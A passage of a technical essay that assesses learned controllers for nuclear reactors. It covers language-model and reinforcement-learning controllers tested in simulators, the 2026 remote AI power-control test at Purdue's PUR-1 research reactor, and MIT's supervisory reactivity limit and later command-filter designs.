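There were no large misses in 2,000 runs, so the testing formula from the Sizewell B case gives an upper bound on their rate of 3.0/2,000, or 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a plant that changed power twice a day, or 730 times a year, that is about one large miss a year. Lee and colleagues say that errors of this size would trigger protective action in a real reactor. If so, the bound is about twice the 0.5 demands a year assumed earlier for a plant with a good conventional controller. About 4,400 runs without a large miss would lower the bound to 0.5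 a year, and would take little computing time. But the bound holds only for the conditions that Lee and colleagues sampled, which were single changes of power from one starting position with every sensor and drive working.

Only 60 per cent of the training scenarios moved a single bank, but the largest version of the model did so in 96 per cent of its test runs, and in 76 per cent it moved bank 2 alone. Bank 2 starts in the part of the core where each step has the most effect, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the model discovered this and worked out a reliable strategy. An earlier result gives reason to doubt this: the version trained on 1,000 scenarios moved bank 2 alone in 78 per cent of runs, when it still failed most of the time. The pattern may simply reflect how the training examples are written. In every example that moves only bank 2, the position given for bank 1 is exactly 180,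 while in the other examples it varies widely. A model that tends to write the most common number will often write 180, and so leave bank 1 where it is.

Another experiment supports their view better. They retrained the model on two starting arrangements, the original and its mirror image. When bank 1 was the partly inserted one, the model moved it alone in 41 per cent of runs, up from 18 per cent. The model had therefore learned something about the effect of position, although it still chose bank 2 slightly more often.

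The largest version of the model moved both banks at once in 75 runs and ended within 5 per cent of the target in only 23 of them, which accounts for 52 of its 53 misses. All the misses came from requested changes of 10 per cent or less, since Lee and colleagues report complete success above that. One bank should have been enough for such small changes, which casts doubt on their suggestion that the model kept the two-bank manoeuvre for cases that needed it. The model's success rate on small changes was 86 per cent, even though the 5 per cent tolerance is most generous for them. A controller that did nothing would pass whenever the requested change was less than about 5 per cent.

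The model did beat the conventional rules in the comparison. A rule that moved the rods in fixed proportion to the requested change ended within 5 per cent of the target in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a version with six settings for different sizes and directions of change did so in 75.8 per cent. Neither rule fairly represents a plant's controller, which would monitor the power and keep correcting it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no advantage over modern conventional control. They also say that the study does not cover abnormal operation, faulty sensors or estimates of the model's own uncertainty, and that the model is not ready to run a plant. For now, they propose that it suggest commands, which a person or an automatic check would test on a digital twin (a computer model of the particular plant) before approving them.

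### Close copies that still break limits

The 48-hour study comes closer to real operation because the controller acts repeatedly, and its earlier actions affect the conditions it faces later. The study also shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. All four networks that Beja-Battais and colleagues trained gave commands within about 1 per cent of the optimiser's on average. But when the networks ran the simulated plant alone, the axial offset broke its limit in 2.2 to 7.8 per cent of runs, depending on the network. It never did so under the optimiser. The network that matched the optimiser most closely differed from it by 0.7 per cent and broke the limit in 4.7 per cent of runs, while one that differed by 0.8 per cent broke it in 2.2 per cent.

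A 48-hour average obscures this because nearly all of those hours are easy. In the failure the paper illustrates, power is rising about 15 hours into the run when grid demand suddenly drops. The network responds badly for a short time, and the offset exceeds the limit. At the best network's failure rate, a plant that followed demand all year would exceed the limit about four times. Beja-Battais and colleagues describe most of the violations as small, but they count every one as a failure, as a plant with a strict limit would have to.

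In a further test, the networks only supplied the rough starting plan, which an optimiser then improved step by step. Normally the starting plan is the previous plan moved forward in time. The optimiser still had to find a plan that respected the limit. With three of the four networks there were no violations in 1,000 runs, and computing time fell by about 15 per cent on average, with larger savings after sudden changes in demand. With the fourth network, 0.4 per cent of runs still broke the limit. The optimiser stops after 30 rounds of improvement, so a poor starting plan may sometimes have left it without an acceptable one.

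This is the most persuasive use of a learned model in any of these studies, but it also weakens the case for removing the optimiser altogether. On the researchers' computer, the optimiser alone controlled 48 hours of operation in under six minutes, about 500 times faster than real time. The researchers have in mind plants that may have slower computers. Even so, an owner who removed the optimiser would accept several violations a year in exchange for speed that the plant may not need.

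### Conditions and physics that the simulator left out

Beja-Battais and colleagues state that their test runs were new but came from the same distribution as the training runs. Even the sudden reversal of demand was a kind of event that the training data could contain, so the violation rates were measured under conditions similar to those in training.

Conditions in the reactor change as the fuel ages. The cooling water might contain 1,000 parts per million of boron early in a fuel cycle and only 50 near the end. To lower the concentration by 10 parts per million, the plant has to replace about 1 per cent of the water early in the cycle and 22 per cent late in it. At 10 kilograms a second, the highest dilution flow in the study, this would take a plant with 250 tonnes of cooling water about 4 minutes early on and an hour and a half near the end. A network trained only on examples from fresh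 fuel could order dilution that had almost no effect, and keep ordering it while xenon built up.

Conventional controllers have a limited range too. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the rule with six settings ended within 5 per cent of the target in only 16.9 per cent of large power reductions, because rods lose their effect deep in the core. The language model succeeded every time. Developers can also add old fuel and other conditions to a learned controller's training data, which helps with any condition that somebody has thought of. For conditions that nobody has anticipated, a rule that an engineer can read still has the advantage.

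Errors in the simulator are harder to deal with, because more tests in the same simulator never expose them. If the real rods were 10 per cent more effective than the simulated ones, a model that sends one command and never checks the result would overshoot a 40 per cent change in power by roughly 4 percentage points nearly every time. Feedback from the plant would correct much of this error. The optimiser has a milder form of the same weakness. Its plans are safe only if its equations describe the plant, and the study tested it on a simulated plant that used the same equations.

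Ibrahim and Lim deliberately simplified their simulator by setting the effect of temperature on reactivity to zero, so that they could study the controller in isolation. In a real pressurised water reactor, opening the steam valve cools the water returning to the core, which raises reactivity and then power. In their published equations, reactor power stays constant whatever the valve does, unless a scenario alters the reactor's own parameters. Yet they found that the trained network's commands depended strongly on reactor power and fuel temperature. If those inputs hardly varied in training, the network may not have learned to respond to them sensibly, and they would vary constantly in a real plant.

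To answer the criticism that their method overfits to one simulator, Lee and colleagues also tried it in a second, PyRK, which treats the core as a single point. They trained a new version of the controller on 10,000 PyRK scenarios, and over 94 per cent of its runs were within 1 per cent of the target. This shows that the method works in two simulators, but not how a controller performs when its simulator is inaccurate. Testing that would require training a controller in the first simulator and running it, unchanged, in the second.

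### Faulty sensors and late commands

A simulator normally gives the controller exact readings, but detectors in a real plant drift. If the detectors beside the upper half of the core read 5 per cent low, a controller that brings the measured axial offset to zero will leave the true offset at about 2.6 per cent. This error uses up about half of the 5-point margin and does not appear in the readings.

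A conventional controller would make the same mistake. A learned one adds a further risk because it reads many inputs, and a faulty detector can produce a combination of readings that never occurred in training. The networks in the 48-hour study take 52 inputs, 12 of which are amounts of iodine and xenon at different heights in the core. The simulator supplies their exact values. A plant has no instrument to measure them and has to calculate them from past power readings, so a detector that drifted in the morning would still distort the inputs that evening.

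Many inputs can also be a strength, since a network could learn to recognise one reading that disagrees with the others. Developers can train for this by making simulated sensors fail at random. A test with noisy sensors provides a little evidence in favour. Ibrahim and Lim's controller achieved more per unit of valve movement than either of the conventional controllers they compared it with. But the noise on the frequency signal consisted of two steady tones of 0.003 and 0.002 hertz, which is nothing like the error from a failed or drifting sensor. They list sensor dropout as future work.

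Delay is a problem even when every reading is correct, because a controller then responds to a state that has already passed. Let x be the error in power, and suppose the controller removes it at a rate k but works from a reading that is d seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

If kd, the correction rate multiplied by the delay, is below about 0.37, the error dies away smoothly. Above 0.37, power overshoots the target and swings back, and above about 1.57 the swings grow. A controller that removes half of the error per second (k = 0.5) starts to overshoot at a delay of 0.74 seconds and becomes unstable at 3.1 seconds. Training in a simulator without delay tends to favour a large k, because faster correction scores better. The same controller could make a real reactor's power oscillate until the protection system shut the reactor down.

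Lee and colleagues' network produces a command in milliseconds, so it adds less delay than an optimiser would, but most of the delay in a plant comes from other equipment, such as sensors, signal filters and rod drives. Ibrahim and Lim simulated a slow valve and the lag of the steam behind it, and they plan tests on real control hardware with measured delays. Training with randomly varied delays should also help a controller handle them, though it would make the controller more cautious.

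### What the score leaves out

Training discourages a learned controller only from behavior that its score penalizes. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the score depended only on the final power, so reaching the correct power through violent changes carried no penalty. Ibrahim and Lim's reward penalizes valve movement as a rough measure of wear, but it ignores the margin to safety limits. Their limit for fuel temperature is 1,500 °C, and a run that peaks at 1,499 °C receives the same reward as one that stays hundreds of degrees cooler, if everything else is equal.

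Ibrahim and Lim use a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per 0.05-second step, which gives little weight to delayed consequences. A consequence 30 seconds away is 600 steps away, so the critic multiplies it by 0.99^600, or about 0.0024. The penalty of 10 for breaking a safety limit then counts as 0.024. This may be acceptable for a turbine valve, where most effects appear within seconds. It would be a serious mistake for load-following with rods or boron, because xenon takes hours to build up and its effects would count for practically nothing.

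However, Ibrahim and Lim report that the learned controller moved the valve less in total and reversed it less often than two conventional controllers, one of them a PID, which they tuned with an automatic search on the same scenarios. The learned controller should therefore have caused less wear in this case. The gain in grid frequency was small. At full power the typical lowest frequency was 58.956 hertz with the learned controller and 58.949 with the conventional ones, and at 80 per cent power it was 58.973 and 58.901. Anyone who tunes a PID controller also has to choose a score and can leave out the same things, but a PID has only three or four settings, which limits the ways tuning can exploit a gap in the score.

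### Retraining, and tests that anyone can repeat

Every remedy so far involves more training, and tests passed before retraining can't be counted towards validating the retrained controller. After Lee and colleagues retrained their model to handle two starting arrangements, the share of runs within 1 per cent of the target fell from 92.0 to 67.3 per cent at the original starting position, although the share within 5 per cent rose from 97.4 to 99.6 per cent. Misses of more than 10 per cent also came back, with a worst error of 10.5 per cent at the original position and 21.2 per cent at the mirrored one. Part of the loss in accuracy may be due to limited data, because the retrained model had only 50,000 scenarios for each arrangement.

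The best answer to this problem is Ibrahim and Lim's proposal for a fixed set of licensing tests that gives the same result every time and that anyone can run on any version of any controller. The eight ten-minute scenarios include a sudden rise in load, noisy sensors and a series of faults. To pass, a controller must, in every scenario, spend no time outside the safety limits, follow demand closely enough, keep turbine overspeed within 5 per cent and stay under a ceiling for the overall severity of the disturbance. The records include an analysis of which measurements drove the controller's actions. An owner could rerun the tests after each retraining to see whether anything had got worse.

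The paper reports that the learned controller passed and both conventional ones failed in the hardest scenarios, but the evidence for this is shaky. It describes pass and fail outcomes as uniform across the controllers in a supplementary check with three sets of random numbers. In that check, the learned controller's average score at 80 per cent power was about 0.78, below the framework's pass mark of 0.90, although the paper's summary gives it a pass at both power levels. Some of the limits are also loose. The grid runs at 60 hertz, but the frequency limit is 49, about ten hertz below the frequencies typical of the runs. The standard change in load is also only 4 per cent.

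These faults could be fixed without abandoning the idea. A more basic weakness is that developers end up training controllers to pass a fixed set of tests. Most of the scenario types in this set also appeared in the controller's training. The eight scenarios also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they were chosen and the formula needs random samples. A developer would do better to use both fixed tests, to catch known faults that return, and thousands of new random runs, to estimate how often the new version fails.

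Advocates can fairly say that repeating every simulator test after each retraining takes little more than a night of computing, but no owner can repeat years of operation in a real plant so easily.

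## The 2026 test of AI power control at Purdue's research reactor

On 13 July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a test of reinforcement learning on a working core instead of a simulated one. A team from the laboratory, Purdue University and the University of Illinois worked from Idaho Falls to correct small changes in the power of Purdue's reactor in Indiana. The laboratory claims this was the first time reactor control had been spread across distant sites, while Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) calls it a first only for the United States. Computer control of research reactors dates back decades, so the distance and the learned model are what was new.

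### A small reactor with a separate rod

The reactor, PUR-1, dates from 1962. Its sixteen fuel elements and three control rods are at the bottom of a pool, and the water circulates without pumps. NRC's *Purdue University; Purdue University Research Reactor* (2016) gives its licensed power as 12 kilowatts of heat. A large power reactor produces about 250,000 times as much. Right after a shutdown from full power, PUR-1's fuel would give off about 700 watts of decay heat, which the pool would easily absorb.

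Purdue replaced the reactor's analogue controls with a fully digital system in 2019. Work began in 2012, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the system on 1 April 2019, according to POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License*. No other American reactor has such a licence. In Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, the reactor supervisor True Miller says staff once knew the power to within perhaps 5 per cent and now know it to a fraction of a watt. A controller that corrects small fluctuations needs that precision. The safety system is also digital, but this is much less of a concern in a 12-kilowatt reactor than it was at Sizewell B.

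*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment in the most detail but does not report the July test itself. In the design it describes, no outside computer can move the reactor's own control rods. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, lets measurements out of the reactor's network and nothing in. Commands go to a separate testbed in the pool, which has its own rod, motor and controller. This rod holds neutron-absorbing indium foils in a sealed plastic case that also displaces some of the water. Purdue finished installing and testing the rod in May 2023, according to *AI ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR 1* (Tsoukalas, 2023). The rod is almost certainly the "auxiliary control rod" in the laboratory's announcement.

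### The path of a command

The laboratory lists the parts of the control loop but not the exact route signals took through them. The loop probably began at the neutron detectors in Indiana, whose readings went to PUR-1's digital twin. A Microsoft cloud service in Virginia connected the twin with high-performance computers in Idaho through DeepLynx, the laboratory's data platform. Software on those computers calculated a rod movement and sent the instruction to the testbed's controller in Indiana, which drove the motor. The detectors then measured the change in power, and the cycle repeated.

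The team first ran this loop with conventional digital control, which tested the network, the motor and the rod without AI. It then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics.

Idaho National Laboratory says the model made the loop "further autonomous", which could mean that the model moved the rod directly or that it only adjusted the settings of the conventional loop. If it only adjusted the settings, an engineer could still read the rule that moved the rod and put firm bounds on its settings, so the test would be weaker evidence about learned control. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) does not clarify which, because it describes the learning model itself as the simulation.

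Purdue has also worked on a filter for AI commands. Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, describes a design in which fixed rules limit the actions available and a learned model forecasts the result of each one. The system scores the forecasts, discards any action forecast to break a safety constraint, and takes the remaining action with the highest score. The fixed rules apply whatever the model predicts, but the safety check can miss a dangerous action if the forecast is wrong. It is unclear whether the July test used this filter.

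### Missing figures

Five figures would let an outside engineer judge how demanding the test was. The announcement contains none of them, and Theos and colleagues report only two, both incompletely.

| Figure | Published so far |
|---|---|
| Reactivity worth of the auxiliary rod (how much it can change reactivity) | A plotted curve, with no total stated |
| Delay around the loop | An average of 390 milliseconds from reactor to twin, from separate tests at Purdue; nothing for the three-site loop |
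| Duration of the test | Nothing |
| Size of the power changes | "Small" fluctuations, with no number |
| Response to a lost link | Nothing for the July test |

The rod's total worth matters most, because it limits the harm that a wrong command can do. Given the delayed-neutron data that Theos and colleagues report for PUR-1, a rod that added 0.0005 of reactivity to a steady core would produce a period of about 135 seconds, and power would double every minute and a half. An operator could handle that. A rod that added 0.003 would produce a period of about 8 seconds, and the protection system would have to respond instead. The rod's worth is probably nearer the lower value, since Theos and colleagues call its effect small and American research reactors normally limit the reactivity of movable experiments.

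### What the test supports

Unlike the simulator studies, the test shows that the control loop can work on a real core. Real detectors supplied the readings, a motor moved the rod, and nobody at Purdue had to move a control rod by hand while the system held power steady.

However, holding power steady is an easy task. In normal steady operation at PUR-1, an operator occasionally moves one control rod slightly to correct slow drift, and the auxiliary rod took over roughly that job. The team has not published how far power would have drifted with no controller, or whether the learned model did any better than the conventional loop. Without those comparisons, the result is little evidence of how good the learned control is.

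The test provides even less evidence about reliability. If the model had run for eight hours without a dangerous failure, the formula from the Sizewell B case would rule out only failure rates above about nine a day, with 95 per cent confidence. Power plant operators would want a controller to cause less than one demand a year on the protection system.

PUR-1 also lacks the physical effects that make a large reactor hard to control. In experiments that Theos and colleagues cite, the water near the top of the pool warmed by about 0.2 °C an hour, so temperature feedback could not have had much effect. There are also too few neutrons for xenon to affect reactivity much. The team does not appear to have introduced faults during the test, and it made no claim about performance over months of service, when the fuel would age and sensors would drift.

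Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division, says that a model with enough fidelity could eventually let AI safely assist in operating a reactor. He adds that in this experiment the reactor's own safety controls could always override the AI. Those controls are a stronger argument for the test's safety than the model's fidelity. When Theos and colleagues followed PUR-1 through two cycles of start-up, power changes and shutdown, the twin's predictions of power differed from the measurements by 9.2 per cent on average. They attribute this mainly to errors in the estimated worth of the rods, along with errors that accumulate from one model to the next. Feedback can correct much of this error in a steady reactor, but a safety check that relied on the same predictions would need a wide margin.

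The protection system's ability to override the test loop doesn't prevent poor control below the trip limits. The override may also fail if the two systems share a detector. The twin takes its power readings from the reactor's instruments, which include four neutron detectors (Chatzidakis, 2023). If the trip relied on a detector that the twin also used, the test was open to the common-cause failure described earlier, though the small rod and low power made that risk tolerable in this test.

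### Late readings, old commands and lost links

A remote controller relies on a network, which creates several ways for it to act on wrong information. The 390 milliseconds in the table cover encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals. PUR-1's digital system updates once a second, so Theos and colleagues calculate that 610 milliseconds remain for computing and displaying results. That figure excludes the time needed to send a command back. If this also took 390 milliseconds, 220 milliseconds would remain. Distance adds little delay, because a signal in optical fibre covers the roughly 4,000 kilometres from Indiana through Virginia to Idaho in about 20 milliseconds.

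A steady delay is manageable. By the estimate used earlier for simulated controllers, a loop with a total delay of two seconds can remove up to about 18 per cent of an error each second without overshooting, which is more than enough for slow drift. A varying delay is more dangerous. If congestion raised the delay to ten seconds and the controller kept correcting at the same rate, its corrections would produce growing swings in power.

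Missing readings can be worse than late ones. If the last reading before an interruption was slightly below target and the software keeps using it, a conventional control loop calculates an error that never shrinks. It may then keep adding reactivity until the link returns or the rod reaches the end of its travel. Theos and colleagues replace missing readings with estimates from a Kalman filter, which normally combines a prediction from the reactor equations with each new measurement. During an interruption, the filter uses the prediction alone. This should work for short gaps, but the filter can't detect a disturbance that began after the readings stopped.

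The same filter can raise an alarm when measurements and predictions disagree. At the paper's example setting, 5 per cent of normal readings would trigger it, or one false alarm every 20 seconds on average with one reading a second. Engineers can add a margin to reduce false alarms. They can also wait for several alarms in a short time, but then a real fault takes longer to detect.

Commands can also go out of date. An instruction to add a little reactivity may be right when the computer in Idaho sends it but wrong several seconds later, after an operator has moved another rod. The equipment at the reactor needs to check when each command was issued and discard old ones. If the network delivers "move out one millimetre" twice, the rod moves two millimetres, whereas repeating an instruction to go to a stated position doesn't move it again.

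Holding the rod still when the link fails is not always safe. If the rod stopped with reactivity at 0.0005 and power at 1 kilowatt, PUR-1 would pass its licensed 12 kilowatts in about five and a half minutes, unless temperature feedback, an operator or the protection system prevented it. A better response is to move the rod to lower reactivity, or to hand control to a simple on-site controller. Either response has to work without the network, so somebody has to install and test it at the reactor beforehand.

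Outside computing also brings outages unrelated to the reactor. If a control loop needs three services and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, independent failures would interrupt it for about 26 hours a year. This hardly matters in an experiment with licensed staff beside the reactor. But Purdue University quotes Chatzidakis on a future in which one control room, hundreds or thousands of miles away, monitors several small reactors to save money. One outage could then cut off all of them. If every reactor tripped whenever it lost the link, ten outages a year would place ten demands on each protection system, the number at which the risk rose twentyfold in the earlier example. An orderly shutdown by local equipment would avoid most of those demands.

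The Idaho team had faced these problems before, when it built a digital twin of a small reactor at Idaho State University. Darrington, Shields and colleagues (2024) write in the software's record that the code was not complex, but networking and policy were significant obstacles. An attacker could also cause several of these failures deliberately, so the defences have to cover hostile commands as well as accidental ones.

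### The case for testing this way

Low-power tests like this one are arguably how engineers should gather evidence, rather than relying on simulators alone or running the first real test at a plant where a mistake could do far more harm. PUR-1 has little heat to remove, and the learned model had access to only one rod, which was separate from the reactor's own. The team also showed that the conventional control loop worked before adding the model, so it had a baseline to return to.

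Work on the testbed has revealed sensor faults that a clean simulation could easily omit. Theos and colleagues found that the rod's ultrasonic position sensor was noisy and sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects, so they moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Averaging introduces a delay, since the mean of five readings taken a second apart gives the rod's position about two seconds earlier. A developer who had trained a controller on exact, immediate rod positions would have discovered the noise and delay only at the reactor.

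Robert Bean, then PUR-1's director, told Purdue University (2019) that small university reactors allow quick, cheap tests, after which researchers could "achieve full-scale deployment". His case for testing on small reactors is convincing, but he passes over the wide range of reactors between PUR-1 and full scale, which have stronger feedback and more heat to remove. The University of New Mexico, a partner in Purdue's wider programme, has tested neural networks as controllers for a microreactor of 1 to 10 megawatts, which even at the low end is more than 80 times as powerful as PUR-1. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026) describes that work only on a digital twin.

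The July test would be stronger evidence in that progression if the team published the rod's total worth, the running time, and a log of readings, commands and delays. Other engineers could then check how demanding the control task was and whether the learned model did better than the conventional loop.

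## The MIT research reactor, where unproven controllers ran behind a fixed limit

Purdue's experimental controller had a small rod of its own, but in the 1980s engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let experimental programs move the regular control devices of a 5-megawatt research reactor, about 400 times as powerful as Purdue's. The programs had passed tests in simulation but had no record on a real core. To make this acceptable, John Bernard, David Lanning, Asok Ray and their colleagues used a supervisory limit, a separate rule that checked each command and replaced any that would make it impossible to stop a rise in power in time. The programs used ordinary equations and rules rather than learned networks, but the limit depended only on their commands and the state of the reactor, so in principle it could supervise a learned controller just as well.

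### The inequality

To raise power, an operator or controller withdraws a rod, lets power grow, and then puts the rod back roughly where it was. The rod has to start back before power reaches the target, because it moves slowly and the delayed neutrons keep increasing for a while. A program that waits until power reaches the target will overshoot it.

The formula given earlier for the reactor period assumed that the rods were still. If reactivity is changing at a rate ρ̇, the same two equations give

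T = (β − ρ)/(λρ + ρ̇).

Inserting a rod makes ρ̇ negative. When ρ̇ equals −λρ, the denominator is zero and power stops rising, even though reactivity is still positive. A rod that can remove reactivity at a maximum rate of |ρ̇| can therefore halt the rise almost at once if ρ is no larger than |ρ̇|/λ.

Meeting that condition throughout a power change would be needlessly slow, since power only has to level off at the target. Bernard, in *Apparatus and method for closed-loop control of reactor power*, a patent filed in 1984, therefore uses a looser condition:

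[ρ − |ρ̇|/λ] / |ρ̇| ≤ τ ln(P₂/P₁)

Here ρ is the present reactivity from all causes, and |ρ̇| is the fastest rate at which the designated rod could remove reactivity, whether or not it is moving. λ is the precursors' decay constant, which the program adjusts as the mix of short-lived and long-lived precursors changes. P₁ is the present power and P₂ the target. τ is the shorter of the observed period and the period that the present reactivity would eventually produce.

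The left side is the time the rod needs to bring reactivity down to the amount it can cancel at once. The right side is the time left before power reaches the target at its present rate of growth. A computer calculates both sides about once a second. While the left side is smaller, the experimental controller can move the rod freely. When the two become equal, the supervisory program stops the withdrawal, and if that isn't enough, it starts to insert the rod. Bernard, Lanning and Ray call a reactor that still meets the condition "feasible to control" in *Use of reactivity constraints for the automatic control of reactor power*, meaning that reversing the rod will level the power at the target.

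Suppose that power is 1 megawatt, the limit is 4 megawatts and the period is 60 seconds, which corresponds roughly to a reactivity of 0.001. Power will reach the limit in 60 × ln 4, or about 83 seconds. A rod that removes 0.00002 of reactivity a second needs 50 seconds to cancel all of the 0.001, so the rule allows a command to leave the rod where it is. At 3 megawatts only 17 seconds remain, so insertion should already have begun, at 1.7 megawatts by this simple calculation. The published inequality allows insertion to begin slightly later. With λ at 0.08, the rod can offset 0.00025 at once, so it only has to remove 0.00075 first. That takes 37.5 seconds, and insertion can wait until 2.1 megawatts.

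The rule is also cautious because it assumes that the period stays at 60 seconds while the rod goes in, when the period actually lengthens. By a rough estimate that ignores temperature feedback, power would peak at about 3.8 megawatts if full-speed insertion began at 3 megawatts, and at about 4.8 megawatts if it began at 3.8.

### Runs with the limit and without it

The clearest evidence comes from two experiments that the MIT group ran first without the limit and then with it. Bernard and Lanning (1992), in *Considerations in the Design and Implementation of Control Laws*, describe a simple controller that withdrew a rod at constant speed until power reached its target, without letting the period become too short. It worked well under the conditions they had tuned it for. In April 1983 they started it with the rod in a part of the core where each centimetre of travel had little effect. The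 controller pulled the rod all the way out to get enough reactivity, and the rod was then too weak to stop the rise, so power overshot. In March 1984 they allowed a shorter period than the controller was designed for. The delayed neutrons were then rising faster than the rod could offset them, and power overshot again. With the limit in place, power did not overshoot in either experiment.

These failures were small and deliberately arranged, but they closely resemble the problem with learned controllers. The program worked well within the range its designers had tuned it for and gave no sign when it left that range. Bernard and Lanning say that something like the 1983 case, in which the rods were withdrawn too far to be effective, happened at Chernobyl.

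Other runs show how the limit affects an ordinary rise in power. In one run from the patent, power went from 2.86 to 4.0 megawatts and levelled off after 116 seconds without overshooting. *Application of the "Reactivity Constraint Approach" to Automatic Reactor Control* (Bernard, Henry and Lanning, 1988) reports a rise from 1 to 3 megawatts on 9 December 1985, using a control blade that could remove 0.000064 of reactivity a second, about three times the rate in the example above. The supervisory program began inserting the blade at 2.25 megawatts. This run used a second version of the inequality, which avoids a term that is hard to measure during operation but has a decay parameter about five times as large. It therefore allowed only 0.00016 of reactivity to remain near the target, where the first version would have allowed 0.00079. Power rose quickly through the first 80 per cent of the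 increase, then slowly to the target.

The test conditions mattered as much as the inequality. Before trying a new controller, the staff prepared the cooling and safety systems for full power, 5 megawatts. The controller could then vary the power, usually between 1 and 4 megawatts, and the supervisory program intervened if a command could take power above a set level, usually 4.5 megawatts. The experimenters could therefore let a bad controller overshoot, and Bernard and Lanning write that the overshoots were "significant to the experiment, but never to the reactor".

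This evidence strongly supports using the limit to run experiments, but it is weaker support for relying on one in routine operation. The 1988 and 1992 papers describe selected runs and give no total, so nobody can calculate from them how often the limit would fail. The runs lasted minutes, with staff watching. The inequality also limits only total power. The patent applies to reactors whose cores behave as a single point, and it states that large water-cooled reactors would need equations that account for position in the core. In the 48-hour simulator study, the learned controllers broke a limit on how power was divided between the top and bottom of the core, a violation that a rule based on total power would not have detected.

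### What the licence still asks for

MIT's own licence relies on the inequality but doesn't conclude that the controller behind the limit needs no validation, though one could argue this if the limit always works.

The usual way to make an automatic controller safe was to give it a control device too weak to do much harm, which is roughly how Purdue's testbed works. In the mid-1980s the NRC amended MIT's licence to allow general use of the digital system. Bernard and Lanning (1986) point out in *Issues in the Closed-Loop Digital Control of Reactor Power* that avoiding the need for the safety system to act then depended on the controller's design instead of the characteristics of the device it moved. Bernard and colleagues took the approval to imply that relying on the controller's design was as acceptable as limiting the device.

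They may be equally acceptable, but they need different evidence. An engineer can measure the strength of a rod and be fairly sure it will be much the same next month. The inequality also depends on correct sensors, a sound model of the core and a computer that runs on time. Much of the validation has moved from the experimental controller to the supervisory program, which is easier to validate because the inequality is short and anyone can read it.

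The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current licence for the reactor, *Renewed Facility Operating License*, last amended in February 2025, says that the inequality reviews the decisions of whatever control method is in use and overrides them if necessary, so no automatic action should ever require the safety system to act. It still requires a documented safety analysis for each proposed controller, and approval by MIT's reactor safeguards committee or an authorised subcommittee. Controllers may withdraw only one control blade at a time, and the safety system must be separate. If the reactor period shortens to a set value, which must be at least 20 seconds, another device sounds an alarm and returns control to the operator. Staff must test that device in any week when they use such a controller.

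These layers exist partly because the licence gives the controllers a lot of freedom. It normally caps the reactivity of a movable experiment at 0.002, enough to produce a reactor period of about 20 seconds, but the cap doesn't apply to closed-loop control under these rules.

### Backup controllers and command filters

Later designs differ mainly in what happens when the limit is reached. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a capable but unverified controller runs the system until it nears the edge of a safe region. A decision module then hands control to a simpler, verified backup. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of this pattern into aircraft flight control and spacecraft. The MIT program's intervention was milder, since it overruled one command and might return control to the experimental controller a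 second later. A backup that takes over completely can follow a consistent plan back to a steady state, but the change is more abrupt.

A command filter leaves the unverified controller in control and alters its commands as little as possible. If the controller commands a rod speed u₀, the filter sends the speed u that minimises (u − u₀)² among speeds that keep the reactor in a state from which it can still recover. For example, if the commanded speed would add 0.00001 of reactivity a second and the safety condition allows at most 0.000004, the filter sends a speed that adds 0.000004. This disturbs the plant less than a takeover would, but it allows the controller to keep the reactor at the edge of the safe region for hours, so any error in the filter's estimate of that edge is more likely to matter.

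Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, filter the power target instead of the rod command. Their simulated 280-megawatt reactor uses molten salt as coolant. A program trained by reinforcement learning proposes power levels and pump maintenance, and a component called a reference governor checks each power level against limits on pump flow and temperature. Three ordinary PID controllers then move the rods and pumps. A typical reference governor changes the old target v to

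v + κ(r − v)

where r is the requested target and κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the predicted response stays within limits. If the plant is at 80 per cent power, the learned program asks for 100, and the governor predicts that temperatures will stay acceptable only up to 90, then κ is 0.5 and the plant receives a target of 90.

The learned program in this design never operates a control rod, which makes it much easier to supervise than one that does. No such plant exists yet, so the demonstrations, which include a simulated year of operation, use a detailed simulator, SAM, in its place. SAM also supplied the data for the faster models in the digital twin, so these demonstrations would not reveal an error in SAM.

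Oak Ridge National Laboratory's plan for a small demonstration reactor was more conservative. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019), in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, put classical feedback control in the lowest of three layers. The middle layer was a finite state machine, a fixed list of operating modes and the conditions for moving between them. The top layer was for more complex decision-making, and they left its details open. They planned to use approved components for safety functions as far as possible. A state machine can carry out a long start-up procedure without machine learning, and engineers can check its transitions one by one.

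GURU, a system from the American company MSBAI, divides authority most explicitly. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and the final decision rests on validated physics. Grosvenor and colleagues insist that a learned model's confidence can't replace the independent check, since the model may be confidently wrong in conditions absent from its training data. Most of their measured results come from other fields. In airflow simulations, their workflow raised the share of runs that reached a stable solution from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent of 100 cases. For reactors, they report anomaly detection, but reactor control is still a research target. The airflow result is encouraging for the workflow but is weak evidence about control, because an engineer can rerun a failed simulation.

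Using a validated physics model to make the decision also takes time, which real-time control may not allow. Lim and colleagues found SAM too slow to run alongside the plant, so they built faster approximate models. If one of those makes the decision, that is the model that needs validating. The MIT inequality avoided this problem because it was simple enough for a 1980s minicomputer to evaluate every second.

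### When the limit and the controller share a wrong reading

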